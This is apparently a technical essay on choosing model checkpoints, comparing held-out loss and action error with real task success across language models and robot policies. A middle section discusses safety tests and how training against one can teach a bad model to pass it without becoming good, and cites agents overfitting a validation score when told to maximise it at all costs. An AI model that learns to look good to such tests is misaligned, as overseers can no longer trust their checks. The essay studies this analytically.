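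Log-probability avoids that mistake because it doesn't reward the midpoint between two good actions. A policy that gives each side a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that drives straight ahead has a very high loss. But so does a policy that always goes right, although it never crashes. *RACE* deals with this by not penalising deviations that are no larger than those between successful runs.

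References can also be wrong. Suppose a reference answer gives 17 × 24 as 418 instead of 408. A checkpoint that assigns 95% probability to 408 and 4% to 418 has a loss of 3.2 on that answer. One that assigns 90% to 418 has a loss of 0.105, so repeating the reference's mistake improves the score. Adding more references won't help if they contain the same error.

Imitation theory doesn't guarantee better performance than the expert's. Foster and colleagues guarantee performance close to the expert's, but they say explicitly that the expert need not be optimal. When the reference comes from a teacher model, the teacher's bad habits are likewise part of the target. Using pre-checked reference answers, as O'Neill and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but a good answer that differs from the reference still raises the loss.

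### Users get outputs, not probabilities

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and separate software picks one. The software may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or sample at random according to the probabilities. This choice doesn't affect held-out loss, but it can greatly change what users read.

Suppose a checkpoint gives a combined probability of 0.1% at every position to tokens that would ruin the answer. This adds about 0.001 to the held-out loss. If the software samples from the full distribution, 63% of 1,000-token answers will contain at least one of those tokens, while with greedy decoding none will. Greedy decoding isn't always better, though. As Veličković and colleagues recount, Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that nucleus sampling, which draws only from the more probable tokens, produced better text than searching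 for the most probable sequence.

Held-out loss also mixes how often a checkpoint is right with how confident it is. Veličković and colleagues study questions with two possible answers, where a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. The loss is then

loss = −a log(c) − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

This formula gives the following results for three checkpoints:

| Accuracy with greedy decoding | Confidence | Accuracy with sampling | Loss |
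| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99% | 89.2% | 0.470 |
| 90% | 60% | 58.0% | 0.551 |
| 85% | 85% | 74.5% | 0.423 |

The last checkpoint has the lowest loss, but the first gives more correct answers with either decoding method. The first scores badly because it is also 99% confident when it is wrong, and each of those answers has a loss of 4.6. That penalty is reasonable if people will use the probabilities to decide which answers to check, but not if they will only see the answers.

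To find out how often this matters in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and they saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of similar length, loss was a very good guide to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two. On strings of 128 bits, loss was misleading because the correlation was positive, so higher loss tended to go with higher accuracy. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst losses on them and was among the most confident. The experiment covered only one small model and one artificial task, but it involved a real choice among checkpoints.

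Researchers have run into a related problem with speech generation models, which they often compare by perplexity averaged over all tokens. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes several replacements, some based on probabilities and others on the generated speech. These agreed better with human ratings and changed how the models compared. The best model was much closer to human speech by these measures than by perplexity.

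### Equal scores, different behaviour

In most of the examples so far, the metric scores the worse checkpoint higher. A metric can also give equal scores to checkpoints that behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently once people use them in new conditions. Neither the training nor the held-out test determines their behavior in those conditions, so it may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

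Cowling trained four seeds of one robot policy on the same 200 demonstrations. Their held-out action errors differed by about 1%, but the four policies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 trials.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how the KL divergence between models with different seeds changed during training. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on rare tokens and content words. Because frequent tokens make up most of an average loss, two models can have nearly equal losses while differing on the words that carry most of the meaning.

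*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) tested on a much larger scale whether models with similar scores can have different abilities. The team trained 26 language models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data in the same order. The models differed in four design choices, such as how the attention mechanism normalises its inputs, and each option was already used in at least one well-known model family. The models scored very similarly on short texts. The team then gave them all the same further training on long documents and tested them on HELMET, a long-context benchmark, with inputs of 32,000 tokens. Scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

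The early measurements predicted very little of this:

| Predictor | Share of variation in HELMET scores explained (R²) |
| --- | --- |
| Average of 16 standard short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| HELMET's own 8,000-token version, before the long-document training | 0.32 |
| Perplexity on the best of 11 text samples | 0.39 |
| Number of harmful design choices (0 to 4) | 0.67 |

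Loss during the long-document training was an even worse predictor, with an R² of 0.06. Bertsch and colleagues did find an early test that worked. They took a model partway through pretraining, trained it briefly on long documents, and measured the result. When they compared two designs this way, the one that was better after 140 billion tokens of pretraining was still better after 2 trillion.

These models differed in design as well as seed, so the spread is probably wider than a team would find among checkpoints from a single run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports that perplexity is a poor guide to long-context ability across different models, but correlated significantly with long-context performance among versions of one base model, LLaMA2-7B, adapted with different methods. It also finds that perplexity on short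 texts consistently predicts performance on short tasks. Perplexity seems most reliable when the candidates are closely related and the held-out text resembles the eventual use.

### Why bias and indifference need different remedies

A biased metric systematically favours the wrong checkpoint, such as one that copies an arithmetic error or a policy that drives into the obstacle. Training more candidates can make this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one that fits the faulty reference especially well. The team has to change the metric or the reference, for example by correcting wrong answers, accepting several good ones or giving decisive steps more weight.

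When a metric doesn't distinguish checkpoints that have a behaviour from those that lack it, choosing by that metric is effectively random with respect to the behaviour. A team that picked one of Cowling's four seeds at random would get a policy that started in about half its trials on average, even though one that started every time was available. Reweighting the held-out set can't fix this if the set doesn't contain the relevant situation. The team needs a separate test of the behaviour, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls a stress test. Extra candidates are then useful, because the test can identify the good ones.

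*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* contrasts failures that vary between seeds with structural failures, which appear in every run. Training several seeds and testing each one helps to tell them apart. The paper's example of a structural failure is a classifier that learns to associate surgical ink with skin cancer, because doctors often mark suspicious moles before photographing them. The ink predicts cancer in both the training and held-out photographs, so any run that learns to use it will score better.

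Choosing a different checkpoint can't repair a structural failure, since all the candidates have it. Training usually minimises the same loss that is used to select checkpoints, so a bias in the reference shapes every candidate before selection begins. The team would have to change the training data, for instance by adding photographs of harmless moles with ink and cancerous ones without it.

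## How much selection among checkpoints changes the outcome

Picking the best-scoring of N checkpoints is a form of optimisation that gets stronger as N grows. The metric has no effect when there is only one candidate, but the winner among a thousand will have an extreme score. Whether that checkpoint is also unusually good depends on how closely the score tracks quality.

### The expected gain from picking the best of N

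Give each checkpoint a score M on the metric (with the sign flipped for a loss, so that higher is better) and a true quality Q. Rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

Q = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is random, averages zero and is independent of M. The team picks the checkpoint with the highest M. Since this gives no information about ε, which still averages zero,

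expected quality of the chosen checkpoint = ρ × e_N

where e_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use an approximation from 1960:

e_N ≈ Φ⁻¹( (N − α) / (N − 2α + 1) )

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into a number of standard deviations. With α = 0.375 and N = 20, the result is 1.87. (McLatchie and Vehtari prefer α = 0.5, which errs on the high side and gives 1.96.)

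The table uses correlations of 0.46 and 0.81 with human judgement, both of which DeepMind reported for its household agents. Gains over picking a checkpoint at random are in standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidates | e_N | Gain if ρ = 0.46 | Gain if ρ = 0.81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.86 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.15 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.49 | 2.63 |

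A team with the weaker metric needs about 1,000 candidates to get the same gain that the stronger metric gives with 20. Finding a better metric is therefore usually a better use of effort than training more candidates.

The best checkpoint has an expected quality of e_N, so the expected selection gap is (1 − ρ) × e_N. For 20 candidates, the gap is 1.01 standard deviations with the weaker metric and 0.36 with the stronger. If success rates vary between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 5 points, a checkpoint chosen with the weaker metric is on average 4.3 points better than a random pick and 5.0 points worse than the best checkpoint.

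The calculation assumes the candidates are independent, but checkpoints from one run resemble each other. If their scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum of 20 scores is half as large, about 0.93.

It also assumes that extreme errors in the metric are rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the expected value of a goal keeps rising as selection on a proxy for it becomes more extreme, if the goal and the proxy's error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. But the paper also gives an example with a heavy-tailed error (one where huge errors are not very rare) in which strong enough selection drives the goal down to its minimum.

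Software bugs can inflate a checkpoint's score. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 has a bug that gives it a perfect score. A team with 5 checkpoints has a 5% chance of having one with the bug, and so of choosing it. With 20 checkpoints the chance is 18%, and with 100 it is 63%.

### Why the correlation among the finalists matters more

A correlation depends on which models are used to compute it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines the relation between a measure and a goal over random machine-learning models. By the time a choice is difficult, however, the team has already discarded the obviously bad models, so the remaining candidates are not a random sample.

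Suppose 18 of 20 checkpoints have success rates averaging about 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the other two are broken and never succeed. A metric gives the broken pair very poor scores and ranks the other 18 at random. Its correlation with success is zero among those 18 but can be 0.95 across all 20. With a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts a gain of 38 points over the average of 63%, which is an impossible success rate of 101%. The real gain is 7 points, all of it from avoiding the two broken checkpoints, which a few trials would also have ruled out.

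*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined how well automatic scores for machine translation agreed with human ratings. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings across 22 systems. Removing two outliers lowered it to −0.01. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

However, a handful of finalists is too few to measure the correlation. For German to English, BLEU scores correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 on the top four. Mathur and colleagues attribute such swings to small samples of similar systems, and don't conclude that metrics work worse on good systems.

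Even without outliers, the correlation is lower among shortlisted checkpoints because their scores cover a narrower range. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.81 across all candidates becomes 0.49 among the 10% with the highest scores, and 0.46 becomes 0.21. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation approaches zero as the cut-off rises. The score is still useful for making the shortlist, but it is a poor way to choose from it, and a different test will probably help more with that choice.

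### The winner's curse

So far M has been the checkpoint's exact score, but a team can only estimate it from a limited number of examples. The winner tends to be a checkpoint whose estimate was too high by chance. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, define the curse as the resulting upward bias in the winner's observed performance.

If 20 checkpoints all succeed in exactly 70% of trials and each is tested 50 times, the standard error of each estimate is 6.5 points, so the highest of the 20 scores will be about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82%. With 1,000 trials each, it would be about 73%. Choosing the top scorer does no harm here because the checkpoints are equally good, but reporting 82% would overstate its success rate by 12 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, likewise finds this bias largest with small samples, noisy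 measurements and near-ties. When one option is clearly better, correcting for the bias is usually unnecessary.

Noise also makes the choice worse when the checkpoints do differ. If a small validation set adds noise as large as the real differences in score, a correlation of 0.81 falls to 0.57, and the expected gain from choosing among 20 candidates falls from 1.51 to 1.07.

Neighbouring checkpoints can differ by chance alone. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark, varied by up to 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They also tested whether small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger models do. The ratio of a benchmark's spread between models to its noise predicted this agreement well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither the spread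 nor the noise did so alone.

For many benchmarks, Heineman and colleagues recommend perplexity-type scores over accuracy because they have a better signal-to-noise ratio. Held-out loss has this advantage too, since it averages over many tokens and can detect small differences. But a larger validation set only makes the loss more precise, not a better measure of what users want.

### A limit on how far selection can move the outcome

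Best-of-N selection is also a common way to improve a language model's answers: the model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The theory for this gives a limit on the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen answers and the original distribution:

KL(best of N ‖ original) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the right-hand side, let u be the share of possible answers that score below a given one. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N answers, u has density N × u^(N − 1). The divergence is the average of log(N × u^(N − 1)) over the chosen answers, which equals log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

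Researchers often treated the formula log N − (N − 1)/N as the exact KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, and that it is close to the true value when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. With two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 2.05 for N = 20 and grows without limit as N increases.

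The same mathematics applies to checkpoints if each one is an independent draw from a training process. Selecting one of 20 candidates then shifts the distribution of possible checkpoints by a KL divergence of at most 2.05 nats. The chosen checkpoint could still behave very differently from the others, and the bound doesn't measure that difference or whether the shift is an improvement.

Choosing among N checkpoints makes no outcome more than N times as likely. This follows from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which derives a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL, whose largest value is log N. If one training run in 10,000 produces a certain dangerous fault, choosing among 20 raises the chance of getting it to at most 0.2%, however bad the metric is. But if one run in 20 produces the fault, the chance can reach 64%.

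Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N draws, chosen by a metric, beats a fresh draw on that metric at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 95% for N = 20. Under the normal model with the same N, the chosen draw has higher true quality than a fresh one about 74% of the time if the metric's correlation with true quality is 0.46, and about 89% if it is 0.81.

### Is validating against a test safer than training against it?

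Training has no such limit, since it can adjust a model thousands of times in whatever direction improves a score. Some alignment researchers therefore argue that safety tests should be used for validation but not for training.

Suppose that 10% of a team's training ideas produce a good model, and that the test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 models, 10 are good and 9 of those pass, while 90 are bad and 9 of those pass too. Half of the 18 models that pass are good, so a team that trains models one after another until one passes raises its chance of a good model from 10% to 50%. This takes between five and six attempts on average.

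Now suppose the team adds a training penalty for failing the test, and that a tiny change in weights would turn any bad model that fails into a bad model that passes. Training will probably make that change. Every model then passes, and the chance that any given model is good stays at about 10%.

The argument's proponents accept that it depends on how common good models are and how much more likely they are to pass than bad ones. If only 1% of models are good, and good models are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. The proponents also concede that real model selection isn't random retrying, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score, not just a pass.

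A published reply to the argument points out that the same rule of probability covers both strategies:

odds of a good model after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Training against a test can make the ratio worse but still improve the odds, before testing, that a model is good. If training raised the share of good models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the team would end up with 60%, compared with 50% from validation. If training raised the share only to 20%, validation would be better. Which approach is better depends on the test and on whether training against it early, before a model can cheat, makes the model good or teaches it to look good.

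The reply also questions whether attempts are independent. A team's ideas have a lot in common, so each failure is also evidence against the next attempt. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance that the ideas work, but a pass after two failures means only about 1%. A team that retries until something passes should therefore count the failures.

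### When the test is the training objective on new data

In this argument, validation has an advantage because the test played no part in producing the candidates. Held-out loss usually doesn't meet that condition, because training has already optimized every candidate for the same measure.

Held-out loss is still an independent test for memorisation, and it can also expose a run that stopped too early or went wrong.

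Selecting on the loss is much closer to training against the test when a fault barely affects the loss or lowers it. Training removed the faults that clearly raised the loss, but the others can remain in candidates with excellent scores, as in the classifier that relied on surgical ink. If good models are only 1.2 times as likely as bad ones to pass a cut-off on the loss, a pass raises the chance that a model is good from 10% to about 12%.

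By contrast, a second test that is as accurate as the first, and whose errors are independent of it, would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. Measuring the same loss on another sample of the same data would not, because it would miss the same problems. To benefit from validation, a team needs a measure that detects problems the training objective misses, such as task success in rollouts or human judgement.

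### Selection over many rounds

A team may use one metric to choose the architecture, then the data mix, then the learning rate and finally the checkpoint. If it compares 20 options in each round and the effects add up, it trains 80 models but ends up with the best-scoring of 160,000 possible combinations. If each round also matters equally, the expected selection gap is four times as large as for one round. With a correlation of 0.46, it grows from 1.01 to 4.03 standard deviations of a single round's effect. Random errors partly cancel over the rounds, but a consistent bias pushes every choice in the same direction.

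McLatchie and Vehtari describe how the winner's curse also compounds when a statistician adds variables to a model one at a time, each time choosing the one with the best validation score. The score can keep improving after new variables have stopped helping.

In practice, this kind of overfitting is usually mild. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs to find cases where the setting with the best validation score did worse on test data than a setting that had led earlier in the run. They excluded runs where tuning had hardly helped, and found no such loss in about 60% of the rest. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Overfitting of this kind is a particular concern with small datasets.

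AI agents can now run hundreds of rounds of model development without a person. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, guided by one validation score. Scores on untouched data stayed close to the validation scores throughout. The agents did as well when they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. With so little feedback, the possible overfitting depends mainly on the number of improvements. For 50 attempts scored on 5,000 examples, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points after the seventh improvement.

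Bertran and colleagues found overfitting when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data.

Scoring solutions inconsistently can hurt results more than using the same data for both search and final selection. Earlier research agents in machine-learning competitions would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of their attempts if they had submitted their best solution instead of the one with the best validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to agents that scored themselves on changing splits of the data, sometimes with buggy code. In the paper's own system, agents that scored themselves beat about 56% of competitors and did no better after 72 hours than after 24.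 With one fixed, hidden evaluation, the figure rose from 72% to 76% over the same period. Choosing the final solution on fresh data instead of the data used during the search made little difference.

These results are reassuring about reusing a validation set, but they compare a metric only with the same metric on new data. In Bertran and colleagues' language modelling task, the agents' improvements in loss were real, but people might not have preferred the resulting models. A team that chooses checkpoints by held-out loss in every round could avoid overfitting entirely and still end up with a model that has all the faults the loss rewards.

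## Robot policies: held-out error compared with task success

Robots offer a clear test of imitation metrics because an observer can usually see whether the robot succeeded at the task. Researchers can run each checkpoint, count its successes and compare that count with its score on the metric.

### Two studies from 2021

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared held-out error with task success in simulation in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which roboticists usually call robomimic. An experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. In one experiment, the team held out 30% of them, trained policies on the rest for 2,000 epochs, and tested a checkpoint on 50 attempts at the task every 50 epochs. In the Square task, the robot has to pick up a square nut and put it on a rod. The best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of attempts,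 but the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in only 2.7%. In Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. All four figures are averages over three training runs.

The winner's curse inflates the best checkpoint's score, but only by about 14 points even if all 40 checkpoints were equally good.

Validation loss was lowest between epochs 100 and 300, then rose, often steeply, while task success kept improving. Overconfidence may explain part of this mismatch. The policies output a probability distribution over movements, so overconfidence can raise their loss. But during the task attempts, the team replaced the spread of the learned distributions with a tiny fixed one, so overconfidence hardly affected the robot.

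In the main experiments, choosing either the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the last checkpoint reduced the success rate by between 10% and 100% relative to the best checkpoint.

Hussenot and colleagues reached the more encouraging conclusion in the same year that a proxy for reward can often select good enough training settings. They trained over 10,000 agents in nine simulated environments, five in which a body has to run or walk and four in which a robotic hand does jobs such as hammering a nail. To imitate a developer's choice, they drew 25 training configurations at random, picked one using a proxy such as action error, and looked up the reward it actually earned. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of algorithm and environment.

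The best proxy was the Wasserstein distance between the states visited by the policy and by the demonstrator. On average, agents chosen this way earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. Action error was a worse proxy, although the agents it selected reached at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases. Checking whether the policy stayed in familiar states worked well for walking tasks and less well for hand tasks. When the learning algorithm also had to be chosen, selecting by action error favoured behavioural cloning even where another algorithm was better, probably because behavioural cloning minimises that error.

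The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The proxy that worked best for Hussenot and colleagues requires running the policy, whereas robomimic's validation loss does not. They also had easier data, because a trained agent supplied the walking demonstrations, while robomimic's came from people, who may act on things that aren't in the robot's current observation. Their candidates were mostly finished runs with different settings, not snapshots from one long run. Their scoring gave some reward to a walker that fell halfway, while robomimic counted a nut that missed the rod as a failure. Even so, Hussenot and colleagues found a large gap on the hand tasks between choosing by a proxy and choosing by the true reward.

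### Four policies on a real arm

Cowling made the comparison on a physical robot. The earlier paper that supplied the models and trials, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), announced the test in advance. The four policies were:

- **ACT**, which directly predicts the next 100 movements.
- **Diffusion Policy**, which turns random noise into a movement. One version learned from the original recordings and another from trimmed copies, without the motionless seconds at the start.
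- **SmolVLA** and **π0.5**, which start from models already trained on other data.

The policies minimise different quantities, so their losses aren't comparable. Cowling therefore also measured each policy's mean absolute action error over the steps the robot would carry out before planning again, and compared the scores with the results of the 930 attempts on the arm. Most of the 82 checkpoints had ten attempts each.

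Error fell and success rose as the number of demonstrations grew. ACT went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. To test whether error added any information beyond the number of demonstrations, Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on that number. The table gives rank correlations, which compare two orderings and run from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). Lower error should go with higher success, so a useful measure of error should have a correlation with success close to −1.

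| Policy | Error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone (95% range) | Among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

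Held-out error predicted task success no better than the number of demonstrations did (third column), although its correlations with success look respectable on their own. The number of demonstrations is also something a team already knows. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations differed clearly from zero.

Noise partly explains that last result. A success rate from ten attempts is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and ACT's seeds differed no more than they would by chance, so there may have been no real difference between them to predict. SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance, but mostly in how often the arm started moving.

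Policies with higher held-out error tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the table's five rows was +0.90. Ranking the rows from lowest to highest error would therefore almost reverse their correct order, one swap of adjacent rows short of a full reversal.

Part of the mismatch between held-out error and task success comes from how far ahead each policy plans. Predictions get worse further into the future, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over only 24. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly, because both were scored over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a slightly lower error than π0.5 (4.98 compared with 5.11) but succeeded in only 38% of attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 73%.

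### The arm that never starts

The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest held-out error in Cowling's study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The arm also never moved in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 9% of the trimmed Diffusion Policy's, but it moved in every attempt with ACT and π0.5.

A policy can learn this and still score well because of how the recordings begin. In each one, the arm is at rest while the operator gets ready, and the correct prediction on those frames is to stay still. The policy can learn from these frames that an arm at rest stays at rest. The held-out recordings begin the same way, so this habit improves its score. Cowling compares this to a known problem with self-driving cars, where a policy trained on data full of waiting cars may stop and never set off again.

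Removing the motionless opening from the training recordings raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Held-out scores got slightly worse, although the trimmed and untrimmed versions were scored on different frames.

Lighting also contributed, because the room was dimmer during the trials than during the recordings. In brighter light, the untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. Error on held-out recordings couldn't have predicted this, because those recordings were made under the original lights.

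Held-out error correlated much more strongly with whether the arm succeeded after it started moving than with whether it started at all. For SmolVLA, the correlation was −0.81 with the success rate among started attempts, but only −0.18 with how often the arm started. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors and similar success rates among started attempts, at 71% and 73%.

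Error fell as the number of demonstrations rose, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.99 for every policy, so the number of demonstrations would probably have predicted success among started attempts about as well as error did. The −0.81 correlation therefore doesn't show that error is useful for choosing among checkpoints trained on the same data.

Cowling suggests testing for this failure offline by showing the policy the opening frames, with the arm at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this test predicts how often a real arm starts moving. The study covers only one task on one low-cost arm, and Cowling describes it as a case study, not a general law.

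### Loss and action error can move in opposite directions

Cowling also scored the checkpoints saved during training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first of the ten checkpoints and then rose to between two and five times that value. Action error stayed roughly level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with many.

Held-out error and task success diverge because the loss measures how well the network repairs a corrupted demonstration at every level of corruption. After long training, the network pulls noisy inputs strongly towards movements it has memorised, so many of its individual repairs to a new demonstration are wrong. But the robot carries out only the final result of the chain of repairs, and that result can still improve.

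Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have selected one from a tenth of the way through each of these runs, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. The two measures agreed for ACT because its loss is itself an action error.

Robomimic had also found that loss rose while success improved. However, Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so the new data can't confirm that success improved as action error fell. The paper recommends using held-out action error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but not to choose between seeds, converged checkpoints or types of policy.

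Loss on the training demonstrations is even less useful for comparing models trained on different amounts of data. A model can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the models with the least data had the lowest training loss, but they also succeeded least often.

### What differs between the candidates

Whether action error picks a good policy seems to depend heavily on how the candidates differ. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) compared 27 simulated policies that varied in one respect at a time. It measured each policy's mean squared action error on whole demonstrations, and again on only the parts that decide success. The selection gaps below are in percentage points of success.

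| What varied | Policies | Whole demonstration: correlation | Gap | Decisive parts: correlation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of training | 5 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Size of the network that produces actions | 5 | −0.70 | 2.9 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | 9.2 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Type of policy | 3 | −0.50 | 25.8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| All 27 policies | 27 | −0.61 | 42.5 | −0.87 | 0 |

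When the policies differed only in how long they were trained, ordinary action error ranked them perfectly by task success. This is the best support for the usual practice of picking a checkpoint from one run, but it comes from only five policies. When the amount of data varied, policies with lower error succeeded less. Cowling found the opposite on the real arm, so a team can't rely on the direction of the relationship.

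An AI agent watches a video of each demonstration and marks the decisive moments, such as grasping, making contact and precise alignment. The method also smooths the policy's predictions as the robot's software would, and tolerates small differences in timing. Restricting the error to the marked moments accounted for most of the improvement. Huang and colleagues tried the method on four real tasks, with only four policies per comparison. It usually did better than ordinary error when the same people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. The results were weaker with different operators, and the correlation had the wrong sign for unplugging in new surroundings.

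A second large study on real hardware was less encouraging. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 281 policies to pick up a network cable and plug it in with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 trials. They tested 67 offline measures and counted a correlation as reliable only if it remained significant after correction for the number of tests and kept its sign whichever policy they removed.

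Only five measures passed, and only among 21 checkpoints of a single policy type. Their correlations with successful insertion ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted movement is, not how close it is to the demonstrator's. No measure predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector, perhaps because grasps fail at the moment of contact, which a recording can't reproduce.

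Testing a policy in a well-matched simulator may be a better substitute for real-robot trials than measuring its action error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports results from SIMPLER, a project that compared six checkpoints on three kinds of task. Success in simulation had an average correlation of 0.924 with real success, compared with 0.308 for action error (with the sign flipped so that higher is better). However, building the simulator takes time and expertise for each new task.

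### RACE: tolerating small errors and discounting later steps

*RACE* tries to get a better ranking from recordings alone. It tolerates small deviations and gives less credit for steps the robot might never have reached. The score takes five steps to compute:

1. At each moment of a successful recording, the checkpoint predicts a short series of actions. The code measures how far these are from the recorded ones, separately for groups such as position and rotation, and averages the larger half of the distances so that a brief large error still counts.
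2. The code finds similar moments in the recordings and measures how much the recorded actions differ from each other there. A chosen percentile of these differences becomes the tolerance η. It is tight where successful runs agree, as when placing an object precisely, and loose where they vary, as when moving through open space.
3. A deviation δ within the tolerance scores 1. Beyond it, the score is e^(1 − δ/η), so a deviation of twice the tolerance scores 0.37.
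4. The code combines the groups into one score for the moment, giving extra influence to the lowest.
5. It multiplies the scores together as the recording proceeds, then averages this running product over time and over all the recordings.

Suppose a recording has ten moments, with a single group of actions, and the checkpoint deviates by twice the tolerance at one of them. An ordinary average of the scores would be 0.94 wherever the error occurred. With the running product, the checkpoint gets 0.43 if the error comes at the second moment and 0.87 if it comes at the ninth. The early error lowers the result more because it reduces the score at every later moment too.

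*RACE* tested the score on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. Each checkpoint had 200 attempts at its task. The paper repeated the ranking with successful recordings from each of three sources. The table gives rank correlations with task success and their 95% intervals. The sign of the loss is flipped so that 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Source of recordings | *RACE* | Validation loss |
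| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.92) | 0.52 (0.01 to 0.93) |
| Another policy's successful runs | 0.79 (0.69 to 0.88) | −0.10 (−0.45 to 0.25) |
| Successful runs with noise added to the actions | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.86) | −0.47 (−0.68 to −0.15) |

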